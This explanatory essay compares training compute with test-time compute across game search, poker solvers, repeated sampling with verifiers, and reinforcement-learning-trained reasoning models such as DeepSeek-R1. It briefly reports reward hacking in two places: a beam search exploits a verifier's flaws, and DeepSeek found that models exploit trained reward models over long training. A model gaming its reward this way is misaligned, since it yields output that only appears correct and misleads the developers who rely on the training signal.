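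Training alone could not raise an agent above about −500 Elo, so the strongest agents also needed a larger search. Perfect play requires minimum amounts of both training and search, and extra compute of one kind can't make up for a shortage of the other.

The earlier table of techniques listed tree search as a one-for-one trade, with 1.6 orders of magnitude of search compute replacing 1.6 of training compute. That entry seems to combine the largest search figure, which comes from weak agents, with the largest training figure, which comes from strong ones. Under Erdil's formula, training gets 62% of the compute for weak agents and 41% for strong ones, rather than 50% throughout.

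Network size also complicates the trade-off between training compute and search, because a network that needs ten times as much compute per forward pass can search only a tenth as many nodes in the same time. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) extrapolated from Connect Four and Pentago to estimate that DeepMind could have made AlphaZero stronger with the same training compute by using a network up to 100 times larger. This estimate assumes that the same scaling law holds for Go and chess, which are much bigger games. Even if it does, a smaller network may be the better choice when each move has a time limit.

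### How AlphaZero learns from its own searches

In these measurements, search substitutes for training, but AlphaZero also uses search to train. It plays games against itself and searches before each move, and the search usually finds a better move than the network would choose without it. Training then adjusts the network to predict how often the search tried each move and who won the game. The next search starts from better predictions, so the same number of nodes produces stronger play, which gives the network better games to learn from.

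Researchers call this method expert iteration. Jones describes it as an amplification process that takes a network from random play to superhuman play without human games. The network can start from random play because the rules determine the result of every finished game. Even with an untrained network, a search from a late position reaches finished games, so the network can learn late positions before earlier ones.

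Most of AlphaZero's training compute goes into search. With 64 nodes per move, generating one position takes 64 forward passes, while learning from it takes the equivalent of about three. If the program trains on each position once, search uses about 95% of the arithmetic. The program does this work once, and every later game benefits from the improved network.

The two kinds of compute can substitute for each other in play, but they depend on each other in training. The network learns by imitating the search, which plays better than the network does alone. The search in turn needs a trained network to avoid searching poor moves and to judge the positions it reaches accurately.

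The network doesn't learn everything that search can find. Brown says in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than top humans when it had to move instantly. The Hex agents that could not pass −500 Elo without more search had the same limitation.

### Poker and the factor of 100,000

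A much larger figure for the value of search comes from poker, where ordinary tree search fails because players can't see each other's cards. Brown illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which rounds won or lost by scissors count double. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays optimally, each move is worth zero on average. A search that looks one move ahead and uses those values can't distinguish the best mix from one that plays rock 80% of the time and the others 10% each. But an opponent who knows about the second mix can play paper and win 0.6 points per round on average.

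In a game like poker, the value of a move depends on how often the player makes it. A program therefore has to choose the probability of each move for every hand it might hold, not just the hand it has.

As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, Brown worked on two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. His early programs computed a complete strategy, called a blueprint, in advance. The last betting round has about 2.5 billion different hands, so the programs grouped similar hands into buckets and played every hand in a bucket the same way. In No Priors' *Noam Brown, Co-creator of CICERO, Research Scientist at FAIR/META*, he compares the number of buckets to the number of parameters in a neural network. The number of buckets grew from 5,000 to 30,000 and then 90,000 over several years of competition.

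In 2015 Claudico, a program built by Brown's team, played 80,000 hands against four professionals after about two months of training on a thousand processors. It lost by 9.1 big blinds (a standard forced bet) per 100 hands, according to *RL for LLMs* (2026), a lecture Brown gave at Stanford. Claudico acted almost instantly, while the humans stopped to think about difficult decisions. After the match, Brown analysed how much the program would improve if it worked out a better strategy during each hand. He says the improvement was equivalent to making the model and its training about 100,000 times larger. In the previous three years he had scaled them up by a factor of about 100.

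The lecture shows this comparison for "a medium-sized poker game" and cites *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), which Brown wrote with Tuomas Sandholm, so the figure doesn't come from the match or from full Texas hold'em. Research in this area usually measures exploitability, or how much a strategy loses on average to an opponent who knows it and responds perfectly. Researchers can calculate this in a smaller game, but the full game, with about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, is too large. Brown probably extended the trend from smaller strategies, since he is unlikely to have trained one 100,000 times larger.

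The method in the 2017 paper, subgame solving, computes a new strategy for the rest of the hand. The simplest version assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far, and can perform very badly if they haven't. Safe versions guarantee that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

The gain is probably so large for the reason Jones gave for Hex. A blueprint has to cover 2.5 billion hands, so the program has to lump many of them together. During play, the cards on the table are known, and each player holds one of at most 1,326 two-card combinations, which is few enough for the program to treat each one separately.

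Brown's figure of 100,000, or 5 OOM, covers only the training side and leaves out how much the search increased test-time compute, so it isn't an exchange rate like the one for Hex. A program that looks up a stored strategy uses almost no compute per decision, so even a modest search increases test-time compute by a huge factor.

Brown's next program, Libratus, searched from about halfway through each hand to the end. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. Training took 3 million core-hours and cost about $100,000. During the match, the program ran on 1,200 processor cores. Even running around the clock for all 20 days, they would have used 576,000 core-hours, about a fifth as many as training.

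Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, cost less than $150 to train and ran on 28 cores. It usually searched only a few moves ahead, which took far less compute than searching to the end of the game. Better algorithms greatly reduced the compute needed for both training and playing, so these reductions didn't come from trading one for the other.

A later system, ReBeL, adapted AlphaZero's training method to poker. Its network estimates the value of a probability distribution over the hidden cards instead of the value of a single position. ReBeL can then search using those estimates and train the network on the results.

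### What language lacks

In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown called the methods for using extra test-time compute in poker and Go "relatively domain specific" and said a general method could bring huge gains. All of the systems above rely on exact rules, a simulator that takes little compute to run, and an unambiguous winner.

A Hex program can list every legal move (at most 81 on a 9×9 board) and compute the position each one leads to. Jones could simulate 32,000 boards at once on a single graphics card. A language model can propose an action, such as changing a company's prices or trying a new drug, but neither the text nor any fixed set of rules determines what would happen next. Finding out may cost money and take months.

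The lack of a clear winner also undermines self-play. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown explains that in two-player zero-sum games, self-play converges on a strategy that won't lose on average against any opponent. Mathematics and conversation have no opponent to defeat, and he expects the same kind of self-play to produce strange behaviour there.

A clear winner may not be enough for a system to learn a game well from only its rules and compute. Brown says in The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore* that this approach worked less well in StarCraft, a video game, probably because players have so many possible actions. He thinks language models need the knowledge they get from pretraining, since learning everything by reinforcement would take an impractical amount of compute.

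Programming and formal mathematics share some of the features that make games suitable for search. Tests can check a finished program and a proof checker can check a finished proof, but neither measures how promising an unfinished attempt is. Developers can still have a model write many complete answers and keep one that passes, or train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

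## Drawing many answers and choosing among them

A language model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, so it can give different answers to the same question. Generating many answers this way is called repeated sampling. It requires no simulator or new skill from the model, and all the attempts can run in parallel. How much training it can replace depends on how often the model produces a correct answer and whether there is a way to identify it.

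### The probability of at least one correct answer

Let p be the probability that a single attempt at a problem is correct. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one is correct is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.01, 100 attempts succeed with a probability of 63%, and 200 attempts with a probability of 87%.

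A model's average success rate on a benchmark isn't enough to calculate its pass@k. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of solving each problem per attempt, while another has a 2% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. With a single attempt per problem, both solve 1% of problems on average. With 100 attempts per problem, the first solves 63% and the second 43%. With unlimited attempts, the first would solve every problem and the second only half.

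Roberts and colleagues show that putting the average p into the formula overestimates pass@k whenever problems differ in difficulty. Doubling p on one problem less than doubles its pass@k, so the gain on easier problems doesn't make up for the loss on harder ones. Researchers therefore estimate pass@k for each problem and average the results. To reduce noise, they draw many more than k attempts per problem and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one correct attempt.

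### Where the power law comes from

The probability of having no correct answer to a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k. The unsolved share of a benchmark falls much more slowly, because the problems left after k attempts are mostly those whose chance of being solved on any one attempt is below about 1/k.

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k, which is the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts, is exactly 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts then leave 9% of problems unsolved, 100 leave 1% and 1,000 leave 0.1%. This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unsolved share by the same factor. A benchmark with more very hard problems has a flatter curve. If the share of problems with a success rate below x is proportional to √x, for example, reducing the unsolved share tenfold takes a hundred times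 as many attempts. The exponent depends only on how many problems have success rates close to zero. If the model has no chance of solving some problems, the curve eventually levels off.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured these curves on five sets of tasks. GSM8K and MATH contain math problems stated in words, MiniF2F requires formal proofs, CodeContests requires programs that solve competition problems, and SWE-bench Lite requires repairs to real software. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem, or 250 for the software repairs, and recorded coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

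| Model | Task | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Eight Pythia models, up to 12 billion parameters | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

DeepSeek's model overtook the best system at the time, which solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite with a single attempt, by making more attempts per problem. More attempts did not help the Pythia models on CodeContests, perhaps because their training text contained less code.

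For most models and tasks, coverage c followed log(c) ≈ a·k^b, where a and b are fitted constants. When coverage is high, −log(c) nearly equals the unsolved share, so that share approximately follows a power law in k, as expected when problems vary in difficulty. The fit was poor in some cases, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the formal proofs.

The curves of models from the same family had similar shapes but were shifted sideways on a logarithmic scale. A weaker model therefore needs roughly a fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts to reach any given coverage.

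Each attempt by a small model also takes less compute. With the same test-time compute, Llama-3-8B-Instruct always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F, but the larger model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so training the smaller one took about a ninth of the compute. Its higher coverage on the first three benchmarks is useful only if something can recognise its correct answers.

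### Recognising a correct answer

Coverage assumes a perfect verifier, a program or model that always judges correctly whether an answer is right. For formal proofs, a proof checker such as Lean serves as one.

Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results when rerun on the same code. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had tests that rejected a solution known to be correct.

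Without such a check, a system can take a majority vote and return the most common final answer. With enough attempts, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, so rare correct answers don't affect the result. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong.

Another option is a verifier, often called a reward model, that is trained to score answers. Its errors matter more when correct answers are rare. Suppose the model is right 1% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has a 17% chance of being correct. Drawing more attempts would not change this percentage.

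Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three stopped improving at around 100 attempts. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

The group scored only the final answers on these problems, so lucky guesses could have explained the gap. To check, the group read 105 GSM8K solutions in which the model had reached the right answer, and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. A better verifier could therefore have used that reasoning to identify correct answers. The group didn't check Pythia-160M this way, and its 57% on MATH may depend more on lucky guesses.

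More attempts can make the chosen answer worse. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analysed a simple statistical model in which a system draws k predictions and a judge scores them higher the closer they are to its own estimate of the truth. With a perfect judge, the squared error falls as 1/k², because the closest of k random predictions lies about 1/k from the target. If the judge's estimate is far off, the error is lowest at some value of k, and further attempts increase it because they make it more likely that a prediction will land close to the judge's wrong estimate.

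In tests with small language models on GSM8K, Halder and Pehlevan again found an optimal number of attempts. Choosing an answer at random, with better odds for higher-scoring answers, worked better than always taking the top-scoring one. The optimal amount of randomness was lower when the judge was stronger.

### Guiding attempts with a verifier

A process reward model scores each step of written reasoning, so a search can use it to evaluate unfinished answers, as the programs for Hex and Go evaluated unfinished games. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one for Google's PaLM 2-S* without human labels. They had the language model finish the problem many times from each step of a solution, and used the share of attempts that reached the correct answer as the step's target score.

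They tested it on 500 problems from MATH. One method generated complete solutions and used the scores to choose among their final answers. Another, beam search, generated several versions of each step and continued only from those with the highest scores. Beam search was better with few attempts but worse with many. On easy problems its accuracy fell as the budget grew, apparently because the search exploited flaws in the verifier. Some of the resulting solutions repeated empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long.

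They also trained the model to revise its answers, using examples with up to four wrong attempts before a right one. These examples never began with a correct answer, so the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The system therefore still needed a verifier or a vote to choose among the versions. Revision worked best on easy problems, where the first answer was often nearly right. A mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked better on harder problems.

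Choosing the best method for each level of problem difficulty matched or beat simple repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example with 64 attempts instead of 256. But this comparison excludes the compute used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts at every problem. Achieving the saving in practice therefore requires a way to judge difficulty with much less compute.

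### Comparing attempts with a larger model

Snell's group then asked whether extra attempts could replace pretraining. They compared PaLM 2-S* with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and was trained on the same amount of text. Both were given the same total compute for training and answering.

Let X be the compute used to pretrain the small model and Y the compute it would use to answer all its questions once. A model M times larger needs M(X + Y). The small model can use the whole difference on its answers, so its compute per question can grow by a factor m, where

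X + mY = M(X + Y), which gives m = M + (M − 1)X/Y

The group set X at 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, and Y at 4 FLOP per parameter per generated token, counting 2 for the model and 2 for the verifier. If R is the number of tokens generated over the model's lifetime divided by the number of training tokens, then X/Y = 1.5/R.

| Lifetime tokens per training token (R) | Compute per question for the small model, compared with one attempt |
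|---|---|
| 0.08 | about 260 times |
| 0.40 | about 63 times |
| 11 | about 16 times |

Training a smaller model saves a lot of compute, which the developer can use to answer questions instead. If the model will answer only a few questions, each gets a large share of the saving. With heavy use, each question gets only slightly more compute than the larger model would use to answer it.

Snell and colleagues' 2024 preprint gives the ratios as 0.16, 0.79 and 22. It omits the verifier's compute, and this omission halves Y and doubles R for the same value of m. Both versions therefore report the same comparisons, labelled with different ratios.

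The group sorted the problems into five levels by how often the small model solved them. Extra attempts usually did better than the larger model on the easier levels or when R was low, and usually did worse on the hardest levels or when R was high. Across the combinations they tested, revision ranged from 27.8% better than the larger model to 37.2% worse, and search against the verifier ranged from 19.1% better to 52.9% worse.

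Difficulty matters so much because pass@k depends on the model's chance of solving the problem in a single try. With 260 attempts, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 23% chance of producing a correct answer. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 tries, its chance is about 0.3%. On the hardest fifth of the problems, no search method made meaningful progress.

In this comparison, the larger model gave only one answer to each problem, so the experiment doesn't show how it would have done with a few more attempts. The budget formula also seems to include verifier calls for the larger model, although it used no verifier. Leaving them out would reduce the small model's allowance under heavy use from about 16 times to 9, which would strengthen the case for the larger model there, but it would barely change the result under light use.

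*Large Language Monkeys* and this comparison are both now dated because their models predate reasoning models, which check and revise their work within a single long answer. Later experiments with open models still support the basic finding. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model with a well-chosen search method beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500, and that a 7-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on both MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME competition. The best method again varied with the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. A fair comparison of training compute has to include the reward model as well as the small model that relies on it.

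### Training a model for repeated sampling

These experiments varied how many attempts already trained models made. A developer who knows before training that a model will make many attempts can also choose its size and training data to suit. Roberts and colleagues call their rules for this choice Train-to-Test scaling laws.

They fix a training budget and a separate test-time budget, C, which is the compute available for each position in the answer across all k attempts. Training uses 6ND and the attempts use 2Nk, so the aim is to choose the N, D and k that give the lowest loss within both budgets. The loss here is the average of −log(pass@k) over the problems in a task, which they model by adding a term to the Chinchilla formula:

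L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

G and g are fitted constants, and the new term falls as a power of k because problems vary in difficulty, as explained earlier. A model that uses its whole test-time budget makes k = C/(2N) attempts, so a bigger model makes fewer attempts with the same budget. The last term becomes G(2N/C)^g, which grows with the size of the model.

With training compute held fixed, the best size now satisfies

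a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b + g·G/k^g

The Chinchilla condition is the same without the last term on the right. With that term, the loss from limited size should be larger than under the Chinchilla condition, so the best model is smaller and trained on more text. Earlier, overtraining made sense because the developer expected many users, but here it makes sense even for a single question if the model can make enough attempts at it.

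Roberts and colleagues also built a version that predicts accuracy directly. It represents the spread of success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The shape of the distribution changes as the model's loss falls. Representing the spread avoids the overestimate that comes from using the average success rate.

They fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on roughly 50 million to 120 billion tokens. Of these, 85 came from an earlier study and 21 were overtrained models that the group trained. To test the laws, the group fitted them to only the 85 earlier models, then predicted the results of the overtrained ones. The loss version had an average error of 2.8% and the accuracy version 8.4%, and both predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved.

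The group then compared the best overtrained model with the best model chosen by the Chinchilla approach on four public benchmarks and four sets of questions written by language models. Each model had a training compute of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and a test-time budget of 2 × 10⁹ FLOP.

| Task | Overtrained model: pass@k (parameters) | Chinchilla choice: pass@k (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
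| OpenBookQA (science) | 1.4% (37 million) | 0.3% (901 million) |
| SciQ (science) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Arithmetic in steps | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Everyday cause and effect | 8.1% (37 million) | 1.4% (901 million) |
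| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |

The overtrained models outperformed the baselines on all eight tasks. LAMBADA is the cleanest comparison, because its 455-million-parameter baseline was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla rule recommends. The overtrained model had 37 million parameters, was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, and made 27 attempts for every two by the baseline. In five of the other tasks, the baseline had 901 million parameters and was trained on only about 5 tokens per parameter. That baseline was too large even by the Chinchilla rule, so those results may exaggerate the benefit of overtraining.

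The advantage remained after the group fine-tuned the models on three of the science benchmarks. With one of the two fine-tuning methods, the best overtrained model reached 66.8% on SciQ, compared with 57.6% for the Chinchilla choice. The recommended amount of overtraining fell slightly, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

Roberts and colleagues therefore advise developers to train a smaller model for longer if they plan to use repeated sampling. Their forecasts extend this advice to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the compute of their largest experiment, although all their models had fewer than a billion parameters.

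The scores are also based on perfect selection, meaning that a correct answer is always picked if any attempt produces one. The group calculated them from the probability each model gave to the correct answer, so no system had to choose among the attempts. On LAMBADA, this is like letting someone guess a missing word 27 times and counting any correct guess. With an imperfect verifier, the benefit of extra attempts would level off sooner, and the best model would be larger. A larger model can be the better choice even where tests can check the answers. On CodeContests, the 70-billion-parameter Llama usually beat the smaller one for the same test-time compute.

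### Exchange rates with cheap and expensive checks

Villalobos and Atkinson based their two exchange rates for repeated sampling on results from AlphaCode. The rate of 6 OOM of test-time compute for 3 OOM of training compute applies when checking is easy enough for the system to test every program it writes, which makes pass@k the right measure. The rate of 1.45 OOM for 1 OOM applies when checking is too hard for that, so the system has to filter its programs and submit only a few (ten in their data). In that case, writing more programs eventually stops helping, because the filter doesn't always keep the best ones.

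When checking an answer takes little compute, test-time compute can therefore replace much more training compute, but at a worse rate of 2 OOM of test-time compute for each OOM of training compute instead of 1.45. The larger range is uncertain, because Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated their curve over twice the range of the data and had low confidence in the result. Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, stopped gaining from extra attempts even when any correct attempt counted as a success.

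A later comparison gives a similar rate for a tenfold difference in training compute. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reports that models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300 to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. MIRI calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio of the two numbers is about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The comparison isn't specific to repeated sampling. It also counts tokens rather than FLOP, and the difference in FLOP would be less if the models with less training were also smaller.

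Whether these exchanges reduce total compute depends on how many problems the system answers. Suppose the rates applied to a model like Chinchilla, which took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train and uses 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. When answers are hard to check, the exchange saves 90% of the training compute but uses 28 times as much compute per problem, so it reduces the total until the system has answered about 140 million problems. When answers are easy to check, it saves 99.9% of the training compute but uses a million times as much per problem, so it reduces the total only for about the first 4,200 problems.

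## Reasoning models and the training cost of long chains of thought

Repeated sampling doesn't change the model, so a problem it solves once in a hundred tries will still take about a hundred tries the next time. A developer can instead train the model on its own successful attempts. This method, called outcome-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), produced reasoning models such as o1. The model learns from complete attempts, so training takes more compute as its chains of thought get longer.

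### One step of training

The developer starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several chains of thought for each problem, each ending in an answer.
2. A program checks the answers and gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for that problem. The difference is called the advantage.
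4. It adjusts the parameters to make every token of an attempt with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of an attempt with a negative advantage less likely.

The version in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 out of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each wrong attempt gets an advantage of −0.6 and each right one gets +1.7, which would be smaller if more attempts were right.

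The reward depends only on the final answer, so training makes every step in a successful attempt more likely, including mistaken ones. Training can separate good steps from mistaken ones only over many attempts, because good steps appear more often in successes than in failures.

If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is 1.6%. The model therefore needs some ability to solve a problem before this kind of training can improve that ability.

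### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI published few details about how it trained o1. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* describes the process as fine-tuning on examples of reasoning and then reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much fuller account of its own models in January 2025.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 different questions. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not use a trained reward model for these questions because it had found that models learn to exploit a reward model's flaws during long training.

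R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A majority vote over 16 answers per problem raised it to 86.7%. The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward didn't depend on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, which takes more tokens.

DeepSeek limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps. When it doubled the limit, both accuracy and answer length jumped. The lower limit on test-time compute during training had apparently restricted what the model could learn.

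R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore began by training on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language, although this reward slightly reduced performance. Next, it fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoning and other text. A second round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used trained reward models for general questions during only the last 400 steps, because using them for longer risked the same exploitation.

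### What long attempts cost

Suppose a model with N = 10¹¹ active parameters generates 16 attempts at each of a million problems, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, for a total of 1.6 × 10¹¹ tokens. Generation and learning together take 8N FLOP per token, so the whole run takes about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

For comparison, pretraining a dense model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Only the length of the attempts varies in the table.

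| Tokens per attempt | Reinforcement learning compute | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 11% |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about equal |
| 1 million | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11 times |

These figures leave out the compute for attention, which would add most to the longest attempts. They also assume that the model needs the same number of attempts at every length.

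Long attempts take time as well as compute, because the model has to generate the tokens of an attempt one at a time. DeepSeek generated new attempts once every 16 training steps, or 650 times in the R1-Zero run. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, an attempt of a million tokens would take 2.8 hours, and 650 rounds would take 75 days. More chips allow more attempts at once but don't make any one attempt finish sooner.

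Developers can reduce the waiting by running generation and training at the same time. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested a method in which some chips generate attempts continuously while others train the model. The generating chips receive new weights as soon as the other chips compute them, even in the middle of an attempt. This method reached about the same final performance as generating attempts in separate batches, but used much less compute because fewer chips sat idle.

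### Effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built this multiplication into a 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy. She defined the effective horizon length as how long a system has to act before it receives a useful signal about whether it is succeeding. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* quotes her estimate of training compute as

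F × H × K × P

F is the compute the model uses per second of its experience, and H is the horizon length in those seconds, so F × H is the compute for one data point. K × P is the number of data points, which grows with the model's parameter count, P.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Filan, Cotra says one data point could be, for example, a predicted word, a ten-minute game of StarCraft, an hour spent on a mathematics problem, or an animal's life up to the point where it does or doesn't reproduce. Her estimates for training a model about the size of the human brain ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, mostly because she didn't know which kind of data point such a model would need.

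She distinguishes a long horizon from ordinary noise. An image classifier that gets feedback on only one guess in ten needs more images, but it can process them all in parallel. A robot making coffee has to walk to the kitchen, start the pot and wait before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. Its developer can shorten the horizon by rewarding each step, if they know the right steps.

In the table above, going from 10,000 to a million tokens per attempt multiplies both H and the compute by 100. But the formula would greatly overestimate the compute for a reasoning model if K × P counted complete attempts. At 20 attempts per parameter, a model with 10¹¹ parameters would need 2 trillion attempts, or 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek used 5.3 million attempts. The model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining, which has a horizon of one token, so relatively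 few long attempts were enough.

### How much a reward can teach

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, measures the same problem in bits of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) compares how much a model can learn from a reward with how much it can learn from pretraining text. Identifying one token among 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities takes about 16 bits. But a partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that for most of pretraining, the model learns at most about 3 bits from each token.

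A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt on average, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average is 0.08 bits because failure is predictable. Even at the one-bit maximum, an attempt of 10,000 tokens provides only 0.0001 bits per token, and an attempt of a million tokens provides a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning on long tasks provides on the order of a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

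He acknowledges that this is an upper limit on information, not a measure of how much a model learns. Developers could give credit for partial success. Information also varies in value. Whether a proof worked, for example, matters more than the exact wording of a hasty website comment.

If each of the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's experiment gave one bit about correctness, the run provided less than a megabyte of this information, yet AIME accuracy rose fivefold. A small amount of information can be enough to make a model use methods it could already carry out occasionally, though it can't teach a model many new facts.

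Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning gives models depth in the areas their developers choose to train, while pretraining gave them breadth. He expects fewer unplanned abilities to appear as developers shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

### Reading the o1 charts

OpenAI's two charts for o1 plot AIME accuracy against compute on logarithmic horizontal axes, where each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. The points lie close to straight lines. Ord explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that a straight line on such a chart means compute has to grow exponentially to keep accuracy rising at a constant rate.

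OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), estimates that each one spans a factor of about 100 in compute. Over that range, test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, and reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. A gain of ten percentage points therefore takes about 2.2 times the test-time compute or about 4 times the reinforcement learning compute.

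The coverage curves for repeated sampling in *Large Language Monkeys* are also nearly straight on a logarithmic axis between 20% and 80%. Ord guesses that o1 does better than repeated sampling, but the chart alone can't show this. Better evidence would be a steeper line or a higher plateau than repeated sampling produces with the same model.

Models' scores are also hard to compare when the models use different amounts of test-time compute. When OpenAI announced o3, it published scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, that were far above o1's. The lower-compute o3 setting used more than 10 times the test-time compute of the lowest o1 setting, and the highest o3 setting used more than 1,000 times as much. OpenAI had also trained that version of o3 on puzzles from the benchmark. Since the two models never ran with the same compute, we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came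 from a better model.

### Ord's exchange rate

On the o1 charts, the line for reinforcement learning is half as steep as the line for test-time compute. Ord infers that matching the gain from 100 times the test-time compute takes about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute, or 2 OOM of reinforcement learning for each OOM of test-time compute. In two checks against other charts from OpenAI:

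- Across o1 and o3, 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute raised AIME accuracy from about 26% to 88%.
- o3 had about 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about 3 times as many tokens to match it.

He found the same threefold difference in tokens between o3 and GPT-5, but this confirms the pattern only if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, which he assumes.

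Even at this rate, reinforcement learning could be worth a lot of compute. By Erdil's rule, if 2 OOM of reinforcement learning compute replace 1 OOM of serving compute, total compute is smallest when reinforcement learning uses half as much as serving. The early reasoning models used far less than that for reinforcement learning, so their developers had good reason to increase it.

Ord also estimates how much reinforcement learning would have to increase to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times as much pretraining compute each time. He assumes, citing Jones and Epoch AI, that 100 times the training compute is worth 1,000 times the test-time compute. He then doubles the orders of magnitude from three to six, which gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

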